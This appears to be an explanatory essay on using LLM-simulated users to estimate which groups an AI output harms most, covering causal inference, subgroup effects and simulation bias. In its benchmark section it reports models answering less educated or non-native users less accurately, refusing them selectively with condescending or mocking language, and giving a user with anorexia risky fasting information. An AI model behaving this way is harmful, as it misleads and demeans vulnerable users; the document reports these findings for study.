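# Can simulated users show which groups an AI system's output harms most?

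## Simulated users and the effects they are asked to predict

A simulated user is a large language model that answers questions or holds a conversation as a particular person or kind of person would. Social scientists use simulated users to try out experiments before paying human participants, and AI developers use them to test chatbots before public release. Some simulated users represent teenagers, people with delusions, or people thinking about suicide, who are among the people a developer has most reason to worry about.

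The overall result is rarely what interests a developer worried about the people an output harms most. A chatbot reply that helps most readers a little can seriously harm a few, and a simulation that predicts only the overall result will miss that harm. Whether simulated users can show this difference between readers depends on how researchers make them, what researchers use them for, and what researchers mean by "effect".

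### Making a language model play a person

A language model assigns a probability to each word that might come next based on the text so far, so starting with a description of a person can change the answers that follow. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) turned this into a method in *Out of One, Many*. They wrote a short first-person passage for each of a set of real participants in American political surveys, giving details such as ideology, party, race, sex, income and age. GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, then continued the passage. One passage described a young, white, upper-class man who was a strong Republican, and asked for four words to describe supporters of the Democratic Party. GPT-3 answered "Liberal", "Socialist", "Communist" and "Atheist".

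Argyle and colleagues called this silicon sampling. They took the descriptions from a survey because the people whose writing fills a training set are not a cross-section of voters. If B is a person's background and V is their vote, the survey supplies the right mix of backgrounds, P(B), and the model has to supply only P(V | B), the chance of each vote given a background. The survey corrects the mix of backgrounds, but it doesn't correct P(V | B) when the model is wrong about a group.

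A description used this way is called a persona prompt, and it can be as short as one line. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives "You are a 40-year old Hispanic man" as a typical example. It also describes an alternative in which the model predicts, as an outside expert, how people will respond, instead of playing the man. According to *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026), the dominant way to simulate users is to give a persona prompt to a model already trained as a helpful assistant.

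A one-line demographic description leaves out most of what distinguishes one 40-year-old from another. Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024), in *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, tried to add the missing detail with life stories. They gave a model an open request ("Tell me about yourself") and had it write roughly 10,000 autobiographies. In one, a narrator past sixty recalls going to school without breakfast and a mother who spent the grocery money on roses. Such stories seldom state every demographic fact, so the researchers questioned the model in character several times to estimate each narrator's likely age, income and other traits. They then paired each real survey respondent with a story whose narrator closely matched the respondent's demographics. They used a base model, which has learned from raw text but has not been trained as an assistant, because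 in their experience assistants answer the opening request briefly and evasively. *Anamnesis* (2026), an open-source platform for the same method, elicits the stories with questions from a real interview study.

A digital twin is based on a real person rather than an invented narrator. Its maker collects the person's answers to some questions and has the model answer new ones as that person would. For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans about 500 questions each, which took each person nearly two and a half hours over several sessions. They put the answers into the prompt as plain text, except for some they held back to test the twin. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI voice interviewer talk with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The full transcript,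 about 6,500 words on average, goes into the prompt, alone or with survey answers. Twins made this way predicted people's attitudes better than demographics alone did. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) still calls every digital twin a lossy representation, since no set of inputs captures a whole person.

Toubia and colleagues included a depression questionnaire, so their twins carry some clinical information. But the median score was 9 on a scale that runs to 61, so most of the twins copy people with few symptoms.

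Researchers can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples of human behaviour. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, gathered 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. They trained models to predict each answer from the participant's demographics, the version of the experiment they saw, and the question. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, started with 384,336 real exchanges with ChatGPT and trained a model to write the human side, including when to end the conversation.

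### Respondents and conversation partners

A simulated user can serve as a respondent that reads something and reports a reaction. In an example from Kolluri and colleagues, a 42-year-old conservative Black woman with a high income reads a headline about how few young Americans have savings, and the model predicts how worried she would be about the economy, from 1 to 7. If researchers show the same personas a different headline, the difference between the average ratings is the predicted effect of changing the headline on people.

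The simulated user's other job is to talk with the system under test, while an LLM judge, another language model working from written criteria, scores the replies. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026), in *VERA-MH*, test chatbots this way on conversations about suicide. Their 100 personas are not based on real people. Clinicians decided how many would be at high risk (30), medium risk (30), low risk (30) and no risk (10). Other traits were drawn at random, and language models wrote biographical details for the clinicians to check. With the recommended settings, each persona holds two conversations of at most 30 turns. The judge then answers up to 35 questions, most of them yes-or-no, such as whether the chatbot asked about the risk and pointed the user to human help. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) has a similar design, with simulated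 users that combine one of five psychological vulnerabilities with one of six aims for the conversation.

Assistant models do not imitate users realistically by default. Naous and colleagues found them too cooperative and too orderly, and Belli and colleagues had the same problem. Their early simulated users wrote several grammatical paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely, so the team instructed them to leave once the conversation stopped being useful.

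Such a test grades the chatbot, but no simulated or real person reports being worse off. *SimAI* (2026), which covers long conversations between 42 simulated users and three commercial models, states that its results describe how a model behaves towards simulated vulnerable users, not what happens with real patients. Inferring harm from a bad grade requires separate knowledge of how such replies affect the people who receive them, and inferring harm by group requires that knowledge for each group. A respondent simulation predicts an effect directly, and a human experiment can show the prediction to be wrong.

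### Effects on everyone and effects on some

A treatment effect is the change in an outcome that exposure to something causes, compared with a stated alternative. Write Yᵢ(1) for the wellbeing of person i after receiving an AI output, and Yᵢ(0) for the wellbeing the same person would have had at the same moment without it. The effect on that person is

τᵢ = Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)

"Without it" has to specify what the person would get instead, because a chatbot's reply to someone in distress could be worse than a referral to a crisis line but better than no reply.

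Nobody observes both terms, because the person either received the output or did not. The statistician Paul Holland called this obstacle the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. Matthew Salganik's textbook *Bit by Bit* explains it with the example of an award that might make Wikipedia editors contribute more.

A randomised trial gets round it for groups and leaves it standing for individuals. Toss a coin for each participant and give the output to those who get heads. Since chance alone decides, the two halves will tend to resemble each other in everything, including traits nobody thought to measure. The average wellbeing of the half that received the output therefore estimates what the whole population would average with it, and the other half does the same for life without it. The average of the individual differences equals the difference between the two averages, so subtraction yields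 the average effect (average treatment effect, or ATE):

average effect = E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

where E means the average over everyone in the population.

That trick fails for any quantity that depends on pairing the two outcomes within one person, such as the share of people an output makes worse off. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) gives the example of a website test in which half the users click under the old design and half click under the new one. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have turned every clicker into a non-clicker and every non-clicker into a clicker. The data look identical in both cases, so the share harmed could be anything from zero to one half, and adding participants would not narrow that range.

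What a trial can do is average over fewer people. The subgroup effect (conditional average treatment effect, or CATE) is the average effect among the members of one group g:

subgroup effect of g = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | G = g]

The subgroup difference between groups a and b is one such effect minus the other:

subgroup difference = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | G = a] − E[Y(1) − Y(0) | G = b]

Statisticians call a difference in a treatment's effect between groups an interaction, and when it is not zero they say the treatment has heterogeneous effects. *Bit by Bit*'s section *Heterogeneity of treatment effects* describes two studies of letters that told American households how their energy use compared with their neighbours'. The economist Hunt Allcott, using data from 600,000 households, found that the heaviest tenth of users cut back twice as much as those in the middle of the heavy-user group. Costa and Kahn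 suspected that the letters would provoke people of certain political leanings into using more energy, but when they matched households to party registrations and donations, they found no group that reacted that way. A plausible account of who will react badly can therefore be false, and a model trained on what people write about one another may reproduce such accounts.

Suppose 1,000 users receive the same output. It raises the wellbeing of 900 of them by 1 point and lowers the wellbeing of the other 100 by 9 points. The gains and losses each total 900 points, so the average effect is zero. The subgroup effects are +1 and −9, so the subgroup difference is 10 points. Even a large, well-run trial would not reveal the serious harm to one user in ten if it reported only the average effect.

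Measuring effects by group reveals the harm only if the groups are divided by a trait related to it. If the 1,000 users are split by age into two halves with 50 hurt users in each, each half gains 450 points and loses 450, so both subgroup effects are zero. If they are instead split by a trait that most of the hurt users share, so that 80 of the 100 fall into a group of 200, that group's average effect is (120 − 720) / 200 = −3 points. This indicates harm, but it is only a third of the 9 points that each of those 80 users loses.

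A simulation can go wrong in the same way and still look very accurate. If it predicted no effect on anyone, it would get the average in this example exactly right but be wrong about all 1,000 users.

The same simulated user can read the output in one run and not read it in the next, which no person can do, so simulation also seems to avoid Holland's problem. Subtracting the results gives an "individual effect" on the model's portrayal of a person. Researchers can check whether it resembles the effect on people only by using human data, which come as averages over groups.

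### Why simulate at all

Researchers usually simulate users to save money and time. Toubia and colleagues paid $37 to each participant who completed their study, or about $76,000 for the final sample. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. Once built, a simulated sample will answer any number of further questions cheaply. Simulation can also keep pace with new models, and Belli and colleagues automated their test so that developers could run it on each one before release. Another reason, raised by Moon and colleagues, is that surveys struggle to reach some people, including the homeless, the ill and the imprisoned.

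In harm research, the ethical reason for simulating users is the stronger one. To measure experimentally how much a dangerous reply hurts suicidal people, researchers would have to show it to them. Moon and colleagues cite the Belmont principles, the American ground rules for research on human subjects, and argue that simulation minimizes harm because no human subjects take part. Belli and colleagues decided against even paying people to pretend to be users in crisis, partly because of the cost and partly because the pretence raises its own ethical questions.

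This argument is strongest where researchers cannot check the simulation's predictions. If a simulation predicts how a headline will change people's worry about the economy, researchers can run the experiment to check. They mostly cannot test a harmful reply on a person in crisis. David Broska, a sociology graduate student at Stanford, told Miller (2025), in *Social Science Moves In Silico*, that an experiment on human behaviour "needs to ground out in human data". It therefore remains open whether simulated users can recover the differences in harm between groups as well as the average effect, and how anyone would know when nobody is allowed to run the experiment on the groups that matter most.

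## What it means for an output to harm one group most

Even a developer who could run every relevant experiment would have to decide what to rank. "The group this output harms most" might mean the group in the worst condition, the group whose condition the output worsens most, the group that gets bad replies most often, or the group that each bad reply hurts most. These can be different groups, so a simulation that ranks groups correctly in one sense can rank them in reverse order in another.

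### Badly off, or made worse

Someone in a severe depression has low wellbeing before opening a chatbot, so Y(0) is low, but that alone doesn't determine the size of the effect, Y(1) − Y(0). *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) describes a large experiment in which the people who started lowest did not react most.

In a two-year experiment covering more than 53,000 students, the City University of New York sent randomly chosen students texts and emails reminding them to renew their federal financial aid. Without reminders, 37% of students filed by the priority deadline in 2017 and 38% did in 2018. The reminders raised those shares by 6.4 and 12.1 percentage points. A college that could remind only some students might choose the ones least likely to file on their own, but Athey and colleagues estimated that this policy would do very poorly. Students with a middling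 chance of filing responded better, as did those with a high chance, who needed only a small push. Students who had not enrolled that semester responded less, presumably because a reminder about aid means little to someone who has left.

Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, studied the same tension in a cash transfer programme in Kenya and found that choosing recipients by deprivation alone was unattractive unless the planner had extremely redistributive preferences. A developer may similarly decide that one point of wellbeing lost by a person close to crisis matters more than two points lost by a comfortable one. That value judgement is defensible, but the developer would still need to estimate the losses. Both studies concern help, and harm from a chatbot may not follow the same pattern, but they do show that a person's susceptibility can't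 be inferred from their starting state.

### Doubling a small risk

Suppose an output raises the risk of a mental health crisis from 2% to 4% in one group and from 20% to 24% in another. The risk doubles in the low-risk group and rises by only a fifth in the high-risk group. But the output causes 20 extra crises per 1,000 recipients in the low-risk group and 40 per 1,000 in the high-risk group. Two analysts with the same data can therefore disagree about which group is harmed most if one uses the ratio of the risks and the other uses the difference.

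Whether an effect differs between subgroups can depend on the scale used to measure it. In an example from *Methods in causal inference. Part 2*, a treatment moves the outcome from 5 to 10 in one group and from 15 to 20 in the other. The effects are equal when measured as differences (5 in both groups) but not as ratios (2 and about 1.33). *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* gives the general rule: if the exposure and the trait that defines the groups both cause the outcome, the exposure's effect must differ between groups on at least one of the two scales. A report of "no subgroup difference" is therefore incomplete unless it states the scale.

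Medical researchers often compare subgroups on only one scale, relative or absolute. Andersen (2021), in *Absolute vs. relative effects*, reviewed the 100 latest randomised trials with subgroup analyses in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Of the 28 with a yes-or-no primary outcome, 17 compared subgroups only on a relative scale, 9 only on an absolute scale, and one on both, while one didn't report its scale. Andersen also reanalysed two trials to see how effects varied with patients' initial risk. In a trial of intensive blood-pressure treatment, the risk ratios were fairly constant across patients, so the risk differences varied more. In a trial of adrenaline for cardiac arrest, the ratios varied substantially and the differences were steadier, so neither scale is reliably the more stable one.

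In the financial aid experiment, the scale used to measure the effect explains much of the pattern. Athey and colleagues got good results from a simple model in which a reminder multiplies every student's odds of filing by the same factor. If that factor were two, a student with a 5% chance of filing would rise to about 10%, one with a 50% chance to 67%, and one with a 95% chance to 97%. All three students respond equally on the odds scale, but the student in the middle gains the most in percentage points.

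The absolute scale is usually the better default for harm because it reflects how many people are hurt. Andersen considers it particularly relevant to decisions and public health, but advises authors to report both scales or at least justify their choice. The subgroup difference defined earlier is an absolute quantity because it is calculated by subtraction.

### Exposure and susceptibility

The examples so far give everyone the same output. Real chatbots answer people differently, and some people use them far more than others. Exposure is how often members of a group receive a given kind of output, and susceptibility is how much that output affects them once they receive it. If e is the exposure of group g to output type k, and s is the harm that one such output does to the group's members on average, then

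expected harm of g = Σₖ e(g,k) × s(g,k)

where the sum runs over all the kinds of output the group receives. Because s is a loss compared with a stated alternative, it is a subgroup effect with the sign reversed.

Suppose people in group A receive a harmful reply in 20% of conversations and lose 5 points of wellbeing each time. People in group B receive one in 10% of conversations and lose 15 points each time. The chatbot does more harm to B, because the expected loss per conversation is 0.10 × 15 = 1.5 points for B and 0.20 × 5 = 1.0 point for A. An auditor who reads only the replies will name A instead, because harmful replies are twice as common in A's conversations.

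A method from demography divides the gap of 0.5 between its two sources. Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, published it in 1955 to compare death rates in populations with different mixes of age, sex and race. In 1973 the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder, who knew neither her work nor each other's, published regression methods with the same aim for wages. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, show that Kitagawa's method is a special case of the later one. Her two-part version multiplies each difference between the groups by the average of the other quantity:

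exposure part = (0.10 − 0.20) × (5 + 15)/2 = −1.0

susceptibility part = (15 − 5) × (0.20 + 0.10)/2 = +1.5

B's lower exposure narrows the gap by 1 point and its greater susceptibility widens it by 1.5 points, so the two parts add up to the gap of 0.5 points. If there are several kinds of output, an analyst calculates both parts for each kind and adds them all up.

Averaging is a choice, and other weights divide the same gap differently:

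| Weights used | Exposure part | Susceptibility part | Gap (B minus A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages of the two groups | −1.0 | +1.5 | 0.5 |
| B's susceptibility, A's exposure | −1.5 | +2.0 | 0.5 |
| A's susceptibility, B's exposure | −0.5 | +1.0 | 0.5 |

Yu and Elwert (2023), in *Nonparametric Causal Decomposition of Group Disparities*, explain such choices as different interventions. If B met harmful replies as often as A does, B's expected harm would rise from 1.5 to 3.0, which gives the −1.5. If A met them only as often as B does, A's expected harm would fall from 1.0 to 0.5, which gives the −0.5. The sign is the same in all three rows, so the conclusion about which group is more susceptible is safe here. The sizes mean little unless the analyst also states the weights.

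The numbers from this calculation don't necessarily describe causes. If people in B tend to consult a chatbot during a crisis, they may feel worse afterwards whatever it replies, and a simple correlation would then overstate their susceptibility. Yu and Elwert make this criticism of the traditional regression version, whose parts describe causes only under extra assumptions. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (Quintero, Stephenson and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem with more flexible versions.

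Yu and Elwert divide a gap between groups into four parts. The first, baseline, is the difference that would remain if nobody received the treatment, and it corresponds to the worse starting state. Prevalence corresponds to exposure, and effect to susceptibility. The fourth, selection, arises when the people a treatment affects most are also the most likely to receive it.

Selection can have a large effect on how much a group is harmed. Suppose that in a group of 100 people, 10 are fragile and would each lose 20 points from a harmful reply, while the other 90 would lose nothing. Average susceptibility is 2 points. If 10 people chosen at random get the reply, expected harm is 0.10 × 2 = 0.2 points per person. If the 10 fragile people get it, expected harm is 2 points per person, ten times as much, although exposure and average susceptibility are the same.

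Two papers give reasons to expect this kind of selection among chatbot users. *Technological folie à deux* (2025), on how chatbots and mental illness may reinforce each other, notes that people with psychosis are liable to form overly confident beliefs on little evidence. It also notes that people with psychiatric diagnoses are more often isolated, and that isolation predisposes people to longer or more frequent chatbot use. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations, found people turning to AI during severe crises, some despite having robust support. Neither paper measured whether the most susceptible people receive the most harmful replies, but both make it risky to rely only on the product of two group averages.

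Harm may also depend on repeated use. According to research summarised in *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026), AI companions can relieve loneliness in isolated people, but heavy and dependent use can deepen it, particularly among those without much human support. If so, a companion may help someone in the first conversation and harm them by the hundredth, and no single value of s describes both effects.

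### What the user-specific benchmarks measure

Several research teams have tested whether models treat users differently, or whether the same reply is equally safe for all users. Most of these tests measure exposure, and some depend on an assumption about susceptibility to do so.

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short user biographies before multiple-choice questions and gave them to GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B. On questions about common misconceptions, all three models were less accurate when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native speaker of English. Claude Opus refused to answer less educated non-native speakers almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.61% when there was no biography. These are differences in what each kind of user receives. The researchers suspect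 that the same users are also less able to spot a wrong answer, and so more susceptible to it, but they state that measuring effects on actual users was outside their scope.

*Who's Asking?* (Kaur, Ayad and colleagues, 2025) varied the asker's role instead. It took 5,107 questions from an online forum for people recovering from opioid addiction and had a model rewrite each as a patient, a caregiver and a practitioner might ask it. Patients and caregivers received answers with about 17% more support and 19% less knowledge content than practitioners did. It isn't obvious which group was harmed more. A patient on the third day of withdrawal may need encouragement more than pharmacology, or may need to know which symptoms are dangerous. The sum over outputs requires a value of s for missing information and another for missing support, and comparing replies doesn't provide either. Audits of whole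 conversations don't provide values of s either. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, for example, concerning replies were most common for simulated users with psychosis or mania and least common for those with obsessive-compulsive disorder.

*Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces U-SafeBench, a benchmark based on the idea that a reply can be safe for most people and unsafe for some. In one example, a user asks how much zolpidem, a sleeping pill, would be dangerous to take. The answer is useful to most people but could be lethal to someone who is suicidal. The benchmark has 157 user profiles, based on medical conditions and criminal records, and 1,507 instructions that are harmful for the user in question. Each model receives a profile and an instruction, and passes if it refuses. The 18 models tested, which are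 now old, had an average pass rate of 18.6%, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 63.8%.

That score measures exposure, or how often a user with a given profile gets the reply the benchmark classes as harmful. Human annotators and GPT-4o had already labeled susceptibility as yes or no, so the benchmark can't show whether the zolpidem answer endangers a depressed user more than a shopping agent's order of beer endangers someone with alcohol use disorder. The criminal profiles measure something different, because when a convicted arsonist asks how to start a fire quickly, the likely victims are other people.

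These studies also differ on whether a refusal is harmful. In and colleagues count it as the safe outcome, while Poole-Dayan and colleagues count it as part of the harm. The latter found that Claude Opus declined to discuss drugs, anatomy and women's health with some less educated or foreign users while answering others. Both positions are reasonable for their own examples, but whether a refusal helps or hurts depends on what the person would otherwise have read or done, which neither benchmark measures.

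*Personalized Safety in LLMs* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents PENGUIN, a benchmark that grades replies instead of recording whether the model refuses. It contains 14,000 scenarios in areas such as health, money and relationships, with up to ten facts about the user, including age, emotional state and history of self-harm. Each model answers once without these facts and once with them, and the replies are scored out of five for sensitivity to risk, empathy and fit with the user's situation. The average score was 2.8 without the facts and 4.0 with them. Because the reply itself changes, the gain reflects less exposure to ill-fitting advice. *CASTLE* (2026), a benchmark for students, and *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026), on models that also read images, likewise compare replies with and without personal information.

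Measuring susceptibility requires holding the reply fixed and changing the person. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to this. The researchers collected answers to health and finance questions from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then had an LLM judge score each answer twice, once for a generic user and once with a user's profile in view. Professionals in health care and finance had written the profiles at three levels of vulnerability. When the judge saw profiles of highly vulnerable users, scores for the same answers fell from 5 out of 7 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). For users with low vulnerability, the answers scored 5 to 6. In a second study, the researchers added up to five facts about the user to the question so that the model could adapt, but the gap did not fully close.

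The two-point drop is a judge's estimate of susceptibility to harm, since nobody followed the advice and lost money or fell ill. It may also reflect the users' starting state rather than the effect of the advice. The highly vulnerable profiles combine problems such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. The judge may be correctly inferring that bad advice harms these people more, or it may be marking the answer down because their lives are already going badly. Kempermann and colleagues caution that the exact numbers depend on their prompt, scale and judge, and they did not validate the judge against a large set of human ratings. The direction of the result is plausible, but ranking one vulnerable group against another would need much more evidence.

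### Offence and damage

Researchers can also ask people directly which outputs are harmful, and the answers differ by group. These ratings measure people's judgements of an output, whereas a treatment effect measures what happened to them afterwards.

How users react to an output can differ from how much it harms them, in either direction. Poole-Dayan and colleagues read Claude Opus's refusals by hand and found condescending or mocking language, including imitations of broken English, in about 44% of those to less educated users. A reader would notice that and might well be offended. A confident wrong answer to a science question gives no offence, but the people least able to notice the error are the most likely to act on it. In and colleagues give a more troubling example, in which a user with anorexia asks how long a person can go without eating and the model replies that most healthy people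 can last a month or two with water. That user might rate the reply as helpful and come to serious harm from it, and a simulated user that predicted the rating perfectly would miss the harm.

### The people inside a group

A ranking of groups by average harm can also hide the worst injuries. Suppose groups P and Q have 1,000 members each, and an output causes every member of P to lose 3 points. In Q, 100 members lose 20 points each and the other 900 lose nothing. The average loss is 3 in P and 2 in Q, so P ranks as the group harmed most, even though the 100 people hurt worst are all in Q. If losing 3 points means a bad afternoon and losing 20 means a hospital admission, most developers would want to deal with Q first. To find those 100 people through subgroup effects, researchers would again need a trait that the 100 have in common.

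Splitting people by demographic traits often fails to separate those who respond differently. *Estimating Heterogeneous Causal Effects of High-Dimensional Treatments* (Goplerud, Imai and Pashley, 2025) reanalysed an experiment in which 1,407 American adults chose between pairs of imaginary immigrants with randomly assigned attributes. The original researchers had split the respondents 13 ways, including by age, gender, income and party. They found that the effect of country of origin on choices differed somewhat by respondents' ethnocentrism, but little across the other splits. Goplerud and colleagues instead used a statistical model to sort respondents by the pattern of their choices and then estimate which traits predicted membership of each group. One group, with relatively high prejudice, appeared to discriminate against immigrants from non-European countries such as Iraq, and splitting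 the sample by age or gender would not have found this group.

The trait that matters for chatbot harm may be a condition such as mania or a circumstance such as isolation. *Self-Expansion Through AI* lists attachment style and patterns of use, alongside age, as factors that change a companion's psychological effects. *Who's in Charge?* found that isolation, relationship crises and conflict with other people were the most common kind of vulnerability in real conversations, ahead of mental health problems. Such traits are harder to use than age or sex because people move in and out of them. Someone with bipolar disorder may be manic in March and well in June, and a woman may ask about opioids as a patient this year and as a worried mother the next. Developers rarely have a record of these traits and have to infer them from what people type.

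## When a simulation could reveal a subgroup difference

A developer who has chosen the groups, the outcome and the scale can create simulated users from each group, show them an output and compare the predicted effects. The usual argument for trusting the result relies on two inferences, each of which can fail even when its premises are true. The first is that because simulated people answer questions much as real people do, their answers will change as real people's would when they read the output. The second is that if the predicted change is right for each group, the difference between groups is right too.

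The premise about answers is also doubtful. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, ran 19 preregistered studies with 164 outcomes on real people and their digital twins. Each twin had its person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, yet the twins' new answers correlated with the people's at only 0.20 on average. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, point out that a model's success on an older study is weak evidence of how it will do on new material if the study's text was in its training data. But the later steps would have problems even with much better twins, so the premise is worth granting for now.

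### How errors in answers become errors in effects

Call the people who receive the output arm 1 and the people who receive the stated alternative arm 0. Let b_g(t) be the error in the simulated average for group g in arm t, so that

simulated average = true average + b_g(t)

Subtracting arm 0 from arm 1 gives

simulated effect in g = true effect in g + b_g(1) − b_g(0)

The error in the estimated effect, d_g = b_g(1) − b_g(0), therefore depends only on how much the error in the simulated answers changes between the arms. A model that makes every depressed persona 15 points too cheerful, with or without the output, gets the effect exactly right. A model that makes them 1 point too cheerful without the output and 1 point too gloomy with it gives far more realistic answers but overstates the harm by 2 points.

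Now let p_g be the share of the population in group g. The two quantities a developer might want have different errors:

error in the average effect = Σ p_g × d_g

error in the subgroup difference between a and b = d_a − d_b

A simulation gets the average effect right if its errors cancel across the population, and it gets the difference between two groups right if its error is the same in both. Neither condition implies the other. If the two groups make up the whole population, both conditions hold only when the simulation gets each group's effect exactly right.

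Ranking the groups requires less. If D is the true subgroup difference, the simulated difference is D + d_a − d_b, and the ranking is right as long as the two have the same sign. The error d_a − d_b therefore makes the ranking wrong only if it has the opposite sign from D and is at least as large in magnitude.

The table applies this to two groups of equal size and an output that lowers wellbeing by 2 points for members of A and 6 points for members of B.

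| | Effect in A | Effect in B | Average effect | A minus B | Harmed most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | −2 | −6 | −4 | +4 | B |
| Every effect tripled | −6 | −18 | −12 | +12 | B |
| Error of −3 in both groups | −5 | −9 | −7 | +4 | B |
| Everyone reacts alike | −4 | −4 | −4 | 0 | Tie |
| Errors of −4 in A and +4 in B | −6 | −2 | −4 | −4 | A |
| Error of +5 in B only | −2 | −1 | −1.5 | −1 | A |

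A simulation that triples every effect still ranks the groups correctly, even though every number is wrong. A developer could use it to decide which group to study first, but one who blocks any output that harms a group by more than 10 points would block this one by mistake. Language models tend to exaggerate effects, as Hullman and colleagues note, but this would not change the ranking if the exaggeration were the same for every group. The simulation with errors of −4 and +4 is more dangerous because it ranks the groups backwards, yet would get a perfect score in any test against the average effect.

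A simulation can identify the worst-affected of ten groups without ranking all ten correctly. It only has to show that group faring worse than each of the other nine. A full ranking requires the right order for all 45 pairs, and errors will appear first in the pairs with the smallest gaps.

High overall accuracy doesn't rule out large errors of this kind. Hullman and colleagues describe a demonstration in which Naoki Egami and colleagues replaced human labels with predicted labels that were 90% accurate. The resulting regression estimate was biased by roughly 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. Both problems would have been much smaller if the labeling errors had been unrelated to the variables in the regression. In a comparison of groups, the errors that matter are those correlated with group membership.

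### Treatment invariance

Perkowski, a researcher at Yeshiva University, has set out conditions under which experiments on digital twins give the right effect. In Hullman and colleagues' summary, the twin's answer in arm t is

Ŷᵢ(t) = Yᵢ(t) + ηᵢ + βₜ + noise

where Yᵢ(t) is what person i would really answer. The term ηᵢ is a fixed bias about that person, for example a twin that is always too cheerful. The term βₜ is a bias that comes with the text of the arm, for example a model that overreacts to any upsetting message. Subtracting one arm from the other removes ηᵢ and leaves β₁ − β₀, so the average effect is right if β₁ = β₀. Perkowski calls this the Treatment-Invariant Simulation Assumption. The model can misjudge people badly, provided that it misjudges them in the same way once the treatment is in the prompt.

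In this form, the assumption leaves out errors that affect one group more than another. Since βₜ is the same for every person, it adds the same error to every group's effect and drops out of the subgroup difference, whether or not β₁ equals β₀. The basic version also assumes that the treatment has the same true effect on everyone, which leaves no subgroup difference to find. Hullman and colleagues add in a footnote that when effects vary, the noise must also average zero among people with the same traits. In practice, the model must not overstate the reaction of teenagers or understate that of people with psychosis, and a developer doesn't know whether it does.

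Perkowski also considers a version in which the two biases multiply:

Ŷᵢ(t) = Yᵢ(t) + ηᵢ × βₜ + noise

The error in person i's effect is now ηᵢ(β₁ − β₀), and the average effect is right if this product averages zero over the whole population. If ηᵢ is −2 for everyone in A and +2 for everyone in B, and β₁ − β₀ is 1.5, the errors are −3 in A and +3 in B. If the groups are the same size, the average effect is right, but the gap between their effects is off by 6 points. With the true effects from the table, −2 in A and −6 in B, the simulation would give −5 and −3, and A would wrongly rank as the group harmed most. A model that stereotypes one group as tough and another as fragile could make such errors.

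### When the treatment changes the person

One reason to expect errors to differ between arms is that a persona prompt leaves almost everything about a person unstated, and the model fills in the rest from whatever text it has, including the treatment.

Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, found this with supermarket prices. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, play a shopper looking at one of 40 products, at prices from zero to twice the normal one. When they asked the model to fill in other facts about the situation, its answers changed with the price. At higher prices, it gave a higher price on the shopper's last visit, a more expensive rival product and a later expiry date. In a real experiment, the price a researcher sets today can't affect the price on the shopper's last visit. The model's purchase predictions were also wrong. In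 a survey of about 1,000 Americans, people became less willing to buy as the price rose, but the simulated shoppers first became more willing and then less.

Gui and Toubia trace the problem to an ambiguous prompt. It could be about what a shopper does when someone sets the price to $6 or when the price happens to be $6. The answers differ because a shopper who comes across an unusually high price is probably in a different kind of shop. In the notation of causal inference, an experiment measures P(Y | do(price)), whereas most of a model's training data reflects P(Y | price).

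The same confusion can arise with chatbot replies. Chatbots tend to give a crisis-line number to people who have said something alarming. If a persona prompt mentions depression and the reply contains such a number, the model may infer that this user is doing especially badly and play her that way. Suppose the reply has no effect on anyone, but the model plays depressed users 8 points lower when the number is there and plays other users the same either way. The simulation will show crisis-line numbers harming depressed people by 8 points and nobody else, when the 8 points actually reflect how badly off the model assumed those users already were. Giving the model the whole conversation up to that point would remove some of the ambiguity, because the user's own words would show what prompted the reply.

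Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, call this user drift. Their example is a simulated 30-year-old man who tries two health coaches. One coach discusses exercise in technical terms, which may lead the model to play him as a serious athlete. The other speaks more generally, and the model may play him as less active. If he prefers the second coach, that coach may be better, or the model may be playing someone easier to please. Both arms of a randomised trial have the same mix of hidden traits, P(traits | persona), but in a simulation the mix depends on the treatment, P(traits | persona, treatment). Lin and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat a simulated experiment as an observational study by default, even though it looks like a randomised trial.

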